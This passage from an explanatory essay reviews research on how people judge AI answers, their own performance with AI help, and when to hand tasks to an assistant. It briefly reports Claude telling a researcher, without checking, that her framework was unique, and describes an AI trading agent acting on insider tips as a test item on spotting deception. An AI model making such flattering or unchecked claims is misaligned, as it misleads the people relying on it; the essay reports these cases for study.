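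In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a much larger effect outside the laboratory. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same question, the site randomly showed either the stored answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones took 0.3 seconds and so seemed to appear all at once.

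Stored answers, which appeared at once, won only 22% of the 474 votes in which a visitor chose between a stored answer and a new one. This counts against the idea that fast answers seem more correct. Chen and colleagues also compared 265 texts that had appeared both gradually and at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were 7 percentage points more likely to call the same words incorrect when they appeared at once.

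Gradual display seems to matter more here than waiting. Among answers displayed gradually, a longer wait brought no detectable advantage. Visitors may have felt that less work had gone into a block of text that appeared suddenly, or they may have skimmed it. Stored answers lost fewer thumbs-up ratings when the answer beside them was also stored, so some of the penalty came from comparison with an answer that was visibly being written.

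Slowness can also count against a system. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people rated AI characters as less competent when replies took longer. A pause may feel more like a lapse in conversation with a character than before a written answer, where people can take it for thinking.

How long Maya waits for a particular answer is poor evidence of whether it is reliable. Switching to a slower reasoning mode may well get her a more accurate answer, but answers also tend to take longer when the question is hard or the provider's servers are busy.

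### What language models know and what people think they know

Steyvers and colleagues tested two other cues, length and expressed confidence. Their experiments relied on information inside a language model about how likely its answer is to be right, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

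The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer, usually with an explanation. They estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own estimate. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations the models gave by default. The table compares how well the participants' confidence and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

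| Model and questions | Share of answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did little better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so even someone with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on how high people's estimates are overall.

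In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations that 179 people read. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

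So length misled people about AI output itself, and we don't have to infer the effect from older psychology research. Length is sometimes informative, because a longer answer can contain a quotation or a calculation that Maya can check. But people here seem to have relied on the amount of explanation while gaining little from its content.

The wording of the explanations also had a strong effect. People's confidence rose as the opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". The experiment used all three openings for the same questions, whatever the model's real confidence, so the wording was often misleading. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than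 with the default explanations.

The study was a simulation using selected responses, and no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Such an assistant might do better, because people could learn to rely on its "not sure". The models are also old, and current ones get many more of these questions right. But better models don't change how people read explanations, which is what the main findings are about.

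### How an average can hide lost corrections

Helping people judge AI output can make them worse at the most important part of the task. The evidence comes from a study by Shi and colleagues, including researchers at Sampura Research, the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, while others asked people to decide whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

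People answered questions alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

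Groups working alone were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions, so the help made little difference on average. But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it.

| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
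| Groups right without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Groups right with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Change | +48 | −56 | −8 |

The groups gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet got right and lost 56 on questions it got wrong, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. With Gemini, they gained about 73 and lost about 53. Their average rose by two points, even though their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

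Which column matters depends on the person's goal. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible could have used Sonnet alone, which scored 65.3%. A reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and the groups with Sonnet's help caught 44% fewer of them. When detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

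Shi and colleagues can't show that the help caused these changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. Weaker participants are an unlikely explanation, because they should also have done worse where the model was right, but accuracy rose there. The pattern is consistent with people moving towards the model's answer. However, "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own in a separate test, which wasn't always the advice people saw.

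Offering alternatives did little to protect people from Sonnet's errors. When the answer Sonnet favoured was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one in a test of spotting deception, and 16% did so when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random from two or three answers would have done better. The list didn't show which answer Sonnet favoured, but the wording of the arguments could reveal it. In one example, the argument for the favoured answer contained a flat statement that a message was truthful, while the argument for the right answer began "one could argue".

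### Self-confidence

Whether Maya should follow the assistant depends on which of them is more likely to be right. She can't observe either probability, so she has to rely on her estimates. Suppose she would be right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, and the assistant 80%. If she thinks she would be right 90% of the time, she will reject advice that would have helped her. On questions about her own market data, she might be right 85% of the time and the assistant 70%. If she puts her own chances at 60%, she will give up right answers for wrong ones. Misjudging herself does no harm when her real and estimated accuracy are both above the assistant's or both below it.

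Most of the evidence that overconfident people reject good advice predates generative AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which people who did badly at logical reasoning tended to overestimate themselves and relied too little on an AI's advice. High confidence can be useful when it is justified. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers who were very sure of their ability questioned an AI coding assistant when its output was confusing.

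In an example from Shi and colleagues, unsure people accepted bad advice. An AI trading agent had bought shares after insider tips and then reported to its manager. People had to judge whether the report was deceptive. The reference answer was no, because the report disclosed the tips. Three people working alone all answered correctly, with confidence ratings of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included an argument for each answer. All three wrongly chose "deceptive", the answer Sonnet preferred, with ratings of 50%, 25% and 50%. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

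People can also confidently accept a wrong answer. Participants who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence than those working alone, even though they corrected fewer of its errors. In one set of cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Going through the steps may have felt like careful thinking even when Gemini had done most of the thinking.

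### Would better-calibrated models solve the problem?

They would solve part of it, but good calibration alone wouldn't tell Maya which answers to distrust. For that, the model's confidence also needs good resolution.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence scores better at picking out errors. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Relabelling all of those answers as 70% would correct its calibration, but the right and wrong answers would still have the same score. Shi and colleagues found this problem when they adjusted models' confidence scores in a similar way. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73, and Gemini's had an AUC of 0.68. A user who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would catch some errors and miss many others.

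The hardest errors to catch are the ones a model makes with confidence. On 39 questions about unsafe household tasks, people working alone answered correctly while Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well language models assess their own thinking, describes research that found highly confident false statements across models and tasks. It also reports that prompting models to reflect on their own thinking can help them express uncertainty more faithfully.

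Even when a model has useful information about its own reliability, its wording may not convey it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has produced an answer, it generates further text to fit that answer and so sounds sure of it. Their experiments don't settle either explanation, but both suggest that the wording needs fixing as well as the underlying confidence.

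People also need a way to act on a warning. When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants got better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. They had only their own knowledge and the model's response, and most didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In everyday use, people can often look things up, so such wording could help them more than it helped the participants. If the assistant's answer marks the 30 days as uncertain, Maya can check the notice clause in the contract.

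## Judging one's own performance and learning with AI help

Maya finds the notice clause, sends her claim in time and gets the compensation. Her director is impressed and asks whether she could review the company's other supplier contracts. To answer, Maya has to judge her own ability, and the successful claim is weak evidence of it because she produced it with the assistant. The claim would look the same whether she had worked out the legal points herself or understood almost none of them.

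The director might want to know how well Maya would do with the assistant, how well she would do without it, or whether she has learned any contract law. If Maya gets eight of ten contract questions right with help, she might get eight right alone or only three, and she may or may not have learned anything from answering them.

### The missing signs of difficulty

When people work alone, getting stuck or having to reread something can tell them that an answer may be wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken these signals, so people, especially novices, accept answers they would otherwise have checked.

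Tessa Forshaw, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, makes a similar argument from experience in *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I'd invented something new* (2026). She uploaded a sketch of a teaching framework to Claude, which replied that nobody else in the field offered anything like it. She believed this for about five minutes before realising that Claude hadn't looked at what anyone else was doing.

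The idea is plausible, but measures of effort give it little support so far. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate the difficulty of logic problems before and after solving 20 of them with ChatGPT, and the average rating hardly changed (5.4 before, 5.7 after). In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who practised fractions with an assistant available rated their mental effort at 7.6 out of 9, the same as people without one, although about a third of those with the assistant never used it. People may still feel effort when they use AI but learn less from the feeling. Pasting a problem into a chat window and reading a long reply also takes effort, but that effort is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

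### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues directly tested how well people judge their performance with an assistant, in two studies published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in February 2026. In Study 1, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had to prompt it at least once per problem. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had got right. The researchers compared the participants' scores with those of 3,543 people in an earlier study, who had averaged 9.5 correct answers on the same problems without AI.

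In Study 2, the researchers recruited their own no-AI group and promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates. Their analysis included 245 people who had ChatGPT and 207 who did not.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

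ChatGPT improved people's scores, but they still did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. People overestimated their scores by about as much with ChatGPT as without it. In Study 1, the overestimate had looked about twice as large with ChatGPT as in the earlier sample without AI, but this difference disappeared in Study 2, which had its own comparison group. In that study, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so on average they allowed for its help about correctly.

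The promised bonus was only £0.50, and everyone eventually received it. The study had no unpaid group for comparison, so it is hard to know whether the money had any effect, but it did not eliminate the overestimation.

Much of the participants' overconfidence about their joint score in Study 1 may have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. After the test, they estimated that they would have scored 11.6 on average without AI, about two points above the average of the people who had actually taken it without AI. They estimated that ChatGPT would have scored 17.7 on its own, about four points too high. Some participants must have entered impossible scores above 20, which may have raised that last average a little.

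If so, the result depends heavily on the model. With an assistant that solved 19 of the 20 problems, the same estimate of 17 could easily be too low. The four-point overestimate is specific to GPT-4o and these problems, and there is no reason to expect the same number with a current model or with tasks such as writing.

### Confidence and the chat logs

Participants' confidence ratings in Study 1 averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. The AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, not far above chance, and for 36 of the 246 participants it was no better than chance.

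Study 2 again found little difference in monitoring between people with and without AI. The AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. Since the AUC tends to rise when people get more answers right, monitoring could be slightly worse with AI despite the similar values, but they don't show a sharp decline.

| Average confidence in Study 2 | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 86 | 83 |
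| Without AI | 78 | 73 |

People working with ChatGPT were more confident in their wrong answers than people working without it were in their right ones. Colleagues who are used to how sure someone sounds when working alone may therefore read too much into that person's confidence in an answer they got with an assistant.

Fernandes and colleagues filtered copies of the problems out of the 11,944 prompts in the Study 1 chat logs, which left 3,074, about a quarter. These included greetings and questions about particular answer options or how confident ChatGPT was. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 22% said they had used it to check their own answers, and 13% described it as a partner.

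Aalto University's press release on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, but the logs average 2.4 prompts per problem. A minority may have sent many prompts, or people may have pasted the question and the answer options separately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in the release that several rounds of prompting might give people better cues for judging their own performance, though the two studies didn't test this.

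Participants had to prompt ChatGPT on every problem, which also limits what the studies can show about everyday use. Someone who would normally solve an easy problem alone and ask for help with a hard one could not make that choice, and people might learn something about their own ability from making it.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

In two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, participants using ChatGPT rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to use it in practice. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2). They expected to do better than other participants but didn't.

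Correlations of this size account for only about 4% of the differences between people in overestimation. The link with critical appraisal was even weaker and was reliable only in Study 2. There was no reliable link with practical ability.

Welsch told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which goes further than the data. The literacy scores were self-ratings, a limitation Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, and people who tend to rate themselves highly will probably do so for both their AI literacy and their test performance. An objective test of AI knowledge would show whether knowledge itself is related to overconfidence. The studies also didn't teach anyone about AI, so they can't show that teaching it makes people overconfident.

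### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how they had done compared with others, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that recognising a good answer takes the same skill as producing one, so someone who can't follow a logical argument also can't see that their answer to a logic problem is wrong.

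Critics argue that much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses that they scored 13 out of 20, whatever their ability. Those who scored 6 overestimate by 7, and those who scored 16 underestimate by 3. A graph of the results would show a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the low scorers have no less insight than the high scorers.

Luck can create the same pattern. Suppose two people usually score 10 and know it, but one has a bad day and scores 7 while the other has a good day and scores 13. If researchers sort people by score, the first looks like an overconfident low performer and the second like a modest high performer. Fernandes and colleagues warn that the usual graph can mislead, citing a 2020 paper by two of the critics, Gignac and Zajenkowski.

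To deal with this, they used a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying skill separately from the score:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is skill, and Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a share between 0 and 1. The bias b moves everyone's estimate up or down. Fernandes and colleagues interpret σ as noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. When σ is above 1, it pulls estimates towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong performers may guess too low. They count a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

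In Study 1, they estimated b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 without AI, and b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 with ChatGPT. The table shows what these values would mean for two people on a 20-question test.

| | Actual score | Estimate, using the no-AI values | Estimate, using the ChatGPT values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak performer (θ = −0.5) | 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Strong performer (θ = 0.8) | 15.8 | 14.4 | 17.8 |

With the no-AI values, the weak performer guesses too high and the strong one too low. The effect disappeared in the sense that both guess too high with the ChatGPT values. In Study 2, σ was again close to 1 with ChatGPT.

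The disappearance is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model reduces the problem of luck, but it gives everyone in a group the same σ. If everyone guessed 13, σ would be very high even though low scorers had no less insight than anyone else. So even the no-AI result doesn't settle the dispute with the critics.

Low scorers still overestimated their scores by more than high scorers did. In Study 1, the 110 people with the lowest scores averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3 on average, an overestimate of 4.5. The 22 people with the highest scores all got 16 and guessed 17.7 on average, an overestimate of 1.7. In Study 2, the gap was similar with ChatGPT and larger without it.

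ChatGPT also narrowed the range of scores. More than half the people in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Scores depended largely on ChatGPT, so they were a poor measure of people's own skill, which is what Kruger and Dunning's explanation is about. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have left people equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing. A better test would measure people's unaided skill first, then check whether the less skilled misjudge their work with AI by more.

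### What students believed about their learning

Maya's director may care less about how she did on one claim than about what she can now do alone. The best-known evidence that people misjudge their unaided ability comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute sessions.

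In each session, students worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. The researchers randomly assigned some to also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and others to use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with input from teachers, that were meant to protect learning. The students then took an exam without AI.

| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
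|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |

These are relative changes, so a student who would have scored 60 out of 100 on the exam after practising without AI would score about 50 after a 17% drop. Most conversations with GPT Base included a request for a solution, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that handing thinking over to AI can get in the way of learning a skill, but that the risk depends on how people use it.

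The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes surveys in which the students said they didn't think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, although it had. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they hadn't.

The GPT Base students' mistake is understandable. They could see that practice had gone well, but they couldn't observe how they would have done with only the textbook, which they needed to know to tell that they had learned less. Even excellent monitoring might not have revealed the loss before the exam. The GPT Tutor students are clearer evidence of poor self-assessment because they misjudged an exam they had just taken, although the surveys don't give an error in points that could be compared with the LSAT results.

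### Why people underestimated themselves on fractions

A more recent experiment found the opposite error. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026), 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then predicted their score on a six-question test without AI. On average, all five groups scored higher than they had predicted. The table shows the two groups most relevant here. The other three had an assistant along with feedback on their use of it, a points reward for using it less, or both.

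| | No AI | Assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 68% | 77% |
| Predicted test score, out of 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Actual test score, out of 6 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Underestimate | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All four groups with an assistant underestimated themselves less than the no-AI group did. This is consistent with AI help slightly inflating people's self-assessments, but the differences between the five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

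One likely reason for the contrast with the school experiment is that participants in the fraction study saw the correct solution after every practice problem. This gave them a running record of their mistakes, which people rarely get when they use a chatbot at work. They also knew they would take the test without AI, so they had a reason to ask themselves what they could do alone.

The assistant's design may also have mattered. By default, it explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only on request. Fewer than 40% of the people who had it without feedback or a reward ever asked for a full answer, and their test scores weren't reliably lower than those of the no-AI group. They therefore had no clear loss of learning to notice, unlike the Turkish students, who learned less without realizing it.

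The contrast with the LSAT studies probably has less to do with AI. People without AI overestimated their LSAT scores by 20 percentage points and underestimated their fraction scores by about 15. Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, and the LSAT problems were harder. People also judged a test they had just finished in one case and predicted their performance on a future one in the other.

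The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. A simple follow-up would repeat the fraction experiment but show the correct solutions to only half the participants. If the others overestimated their test scores, that would be good evidence that feedback had kept people's expectations down.

### Koch's decoupling model

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI separates four things that normally go together: the quality of a person's output, their understanding, their calibration and their opinion of their own ability. Koch considers it too crude to say, as some commentators do, that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. A beginner's essay usually reads like a beginner's, so the writer can learn something about their own understanding by looking at it, but an essay written with AI may read like an expert's.

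In Koch's model, which he calls "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling", output improves much more than understanding does. People then think more highly of themselves as the output improves, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch reviewed existing research and collected no new data.

The claim about output and understanding has the best support. GPT Base raised the Turkish students' practice grades but lowered their exam grades. In the fraction experiment, practice scores were higher with the assistant, but test scores were no better.

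The evidence on self-rated ability is mixed. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi name the error that Koch has in mind, in which people take AI-assisted work as proof of what they can do by themselves. Koch cites a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and others in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. But in Study 1 of the LSAT research, people's estimates of how they would do without AI were 11.6 both before and after they solved 20 problems with ChatGPT, although their opinion of ChatGPT rose. The study covered a single sitting, and months of good work with an assistant could have a different effect.

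People may also divide credit unfairly without changing their opinion of their ability. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports an experiment in which 342 Chinese undergraduates answered questions alone before some of them consulted ChatGPT and answered again. Access to ChatGPT raised their final confidence, although they accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. Ren also measured how far students credited themselves for right answers while blaming the AI or the task for wrong ones. This bias was twice as strong in students who used ChatGPT freely as in those also asked to reflect before answering. People make excuses for themselves without AI too, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT increased the bias.

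Koch's claim about calibration is the weakest. Koch describes a widening gap in the LSAT research, but in Study 2 the gap was the same with and without ChatGPT. Koch's wording allows for calibration that merely fails to improve, but then only an improvement could count against the model. In the fraction experiment, predictions were, if anything, closer to the truth with an assistant. Koch can explain that too, because he expects expertise, outside feedback and deliberate reflection to limit the problem. These exceptions are reasonable, but with enough of them the model could fit almost any result.

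Koch acknowledges that the evidence covers few kinds of task and offers testable predictions. One is that explanations that merely read well will raise people's confidence more than their calibration, while explanations that show where a person's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration. A good test of the whole model would have people do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then estimate their score on each. Before she answers her director, Maya could try a small version by working through five clauses from old contracts alone, writing down how many she expects to have understood correctly, and asking the company's lawyer to mark her work.

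## Deciding which tasks to hand to the assistant

Suppose the lawyer marks Maya's answers and finds that she understood three of the five clauses. She takes the job of reviewing forty contracts anyway, on condition that the lawyer will look at anything difficult. Before she writes a prompt, she has to decide whether to use the assistant and for which part of the review. It could list the renewal dates, flag unusual clauses, recommend which contracts to renegotiate or write the report to her director. Tankelevitch and colleagues call this choice an "automation strategy", and it determines what work will be left for her.

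### Comparing the work with and without the assistant

The assistant saves time if

prompting + checking + (chance of a bad result × repair) < doing the task alone

Say Maya needs 30 minutes to summarise a contract herself. With the assistant, she spends 3 minutes on the prompt and 10 on checking, and one summary in four needs 20 minutes of repair, which adds an average of 5 minutes per contract. Her average is then 3 + 10 + 5 = 18 minutes, which saves her eight hours over forty contracts. But if she has to read most of the contract to check a summary, checking might take 25 minutes. The average would then rise to 33 minutes, and she would be quicker alone.

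A task is good to hand over when checking the result is much quicker than doing the work. Listing contract renewal dates fits this description if the assistant gives the clause number for each date, because the user can look them up in seconds. Recommending which contracts to renegotiate probably doesn't, because the user would have to weigh the same facts to know whether the recommendation was sound.

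Setting up the work also takes time. Researchers who study how non-programmers automate their own tasks call this the "attention investment" problem. Automating a task is worthwhile only if it saves more attention later than it takes to set up. If Maya spends two hours developing a reliable prompt and uses it on forty contracts, the setup adds three minutes per contract, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a single contract.

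Maya also has to compare quality. Suppose that out of 100 important clauses, she would miss 6 working alone and the assistant would miss 10. If she catches 7 of those 10 when she checks its work, only 3 are missed, so the review is more accurate as well as faster. If she catches only 2, then 8 are missed, and the review is faster but less accurate. She needs to know how well she does the task and how well she catches the assistant's mistakes in it, and few people keep records of either.

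Handing over one part of a job can also disrupt the rest. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe early users of GitHub Copilot who felt pushed into writing code before they had planned the overall design. Some wrote extra comments to steer Copilot and then spent time deleting them. In another study they cite, Copilot produced long pieces of code with errors, and students had to keep switching between writing, reading and debugging. The students found this hard but still strongly preferred having Copilot, so preference for a tool is not good evidence that it saves effort. Some experienced users turned off the automatic suggestions and asked for one only when the work was repetitive or they weren't sure what to do next.

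Newer tools produce output that needs less repair, so these complaints may be out of date. Users still have to make the comparison and repeat it as the tools improve, because a task that wasn't worth handing over last year may be worth it now.

### Self-confidence and cognitive offloading

People usually make a quicker, less deliberate choice instead of doing this calculation. Psychologists study such choices as cognitive offloading, which Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert described in 2016 as using physical actions or external tools to change what a task requires, so that it takes less mental work. Writing a shopping list and setting a phone reminder are both examples. An assistant can take over much more than memory, including coming up with ideas and arranging them into an argument.

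People with less confidence in their memory or knowledge set more reminders and look up more information. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which low self-confidence led to more offloading even after the researchers accounted for people's actual performance. If two people would each remember eight out of ten appointments, the one who expects to remember five will tend to set more reminders than the one who expects to remember nine, although both need them equally.

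An unnecessary request to an assistant can do more harm than an unnecessary reminder, which wastes a few seconds. The assistant's answer may be wrong, and the person doesn't find out that they could have managed alone. If Maya thinks she is hopeless at contracts, she may hand over even the clauses she would have understood.

There is less evidence that the same thing happens with generative AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues point to less experienced programmers who relied on Copilot before attempting a task themselves, but they also cite a study that found no overreliance among beginners. Inexperienced programmers tend to be less able as well as less confident, so these studies can't separate the effects of ability and confidence the way the reminder experiments did.

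### What workers and students report

The best-known evidence about confidence and AI use at work comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) conducted through the online platform Prolific. Participants described 936 real tasks for which they had used generative AI. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six mental activities take more or less effort. These activities came from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from recalling ideas to evaluating them.

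Lee and colleagues then used regression models to estimate how confidence related to people's answers, holding constant other factors such as the type of task, age, occupation and general tendency to reflect on their work. People with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking and perceived less effort. People with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking and perceived more effort, particularly in evaluating and applying the AI's answers.

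Participants' descriptions suggest that AI shifted their effort from doing tasks to overseeing them. They spent less time gathering information and more time verifying it, and when AI drafted something, they had to adapt it to their needs. Some didn't think critically because they were short of time or didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer. Others relied on AI for routine or low-stakes tasks, which may have been reasonable.

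Nobody watched the participants work, so the survey can't show how much critical thinking they actually did. People who fail to question an answer may not notice there was anything to question, in which case they can't report the failure. The survey also began with examples of critical thinking, which helped participants recognise it but may have encouraged them to report it. They had to remember or imagine doing the task without AI to say whether it had reduced their effort. Even if every answer was accurate, the survey can't show whether confidence in AI leads people to think less or whether people are most confident in AI on tasks that need little thought.

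Reliance on self-reports is a common weakness in research on AI and cognition. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* collected 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review looked only for harms, so it can't show how often studies find benefits.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) also relied on self-reports in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. Between April and June 2025, they surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The survey measured routine AI use in coursework and three habits of thought.

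| Habit | What it means | Association with routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Noticing gaps in one's own understanding | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | Questioning evidence and considering alternatives | −0.41 |
| Need for understanding | Wanting to know why something works | −0.21 |

The model predicts that a student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average will score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. The pattern also held for students with prior AI experience.

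To the researchers' surprise, the students most prone to it were those who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers. This is compatible with the finding that low confidence leads to offloading, because a student can easily feel confident with computers but not about physics or statistics.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits and weaker habits make them rely on it more. A single survey can't establish this, and they acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. Students who already dislike puzzling over problems may use AI more. Surveying the same students over several terms would help show which comes first.

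### The "metacognitive laziness" experiment

Fan and colleagues introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" in 2024, when reporting a randomised experiment with 117 university students. The students read material, wrote an essay and revised it. During the revision, one group could use ChatGPT, a second could consult a human expert, a third had checklist tools for comparing their essay with the marking criteria, and a control group had no extra help. The researchers instructed ChatGPT not to write the essay for students, but some still pasted in sentences it had offered as examples.

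| What the researchers measured | Result for the ChatGPT group |
|---|---|
| Improvement in essay score | About 2 points more than each of the other groups |
| Knowledge gained | No reliable difference between groups |
| Applying the knowledge in a new context | No reliable difference between groups |
| Intrinsic motivation (interest in the task itself) | No reliable difference between groups |
| Actions while revising | Less reading than the control group and more visits to the instructions and criteria, but no difference in planning or monitoring |

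The evidence for laziness comes mainly from software records of the order in which students acted. Students with ChatGPT kept moving between revising, asking ChatGPT and evaluating their essay. Students with the human expert more often returned to the reading after revising, or moved between the instructions and evaluating their essay. Fan and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT group might be depending on AI to do some of their metacognition for them.

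The results could be read as laziness, but that is a strong word for them. The ChatGPT group monitored and planned as often as the control group and looked at the criteria more. Only the checklist increased how often students evaluated their work, so the human expert did no better than ChatGPT in this respect. The study also put all interaction with ChatGPT in a separate category, so a student who asked whether a paragraph met the criteria and then thought hard about the reply would have been recorded as using ChatGPT. "Laziness" also suggests a lack of motivation, which didn't show up in the questionnaire.

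Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no dedicated measure of metacognitive laziness and that the experiment was small. With about 29 students per group, it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in knowledge. The experiment gives good evidence that ChatGPT improved the essays, but it can't establish that ChatGPT had no effect on learning.

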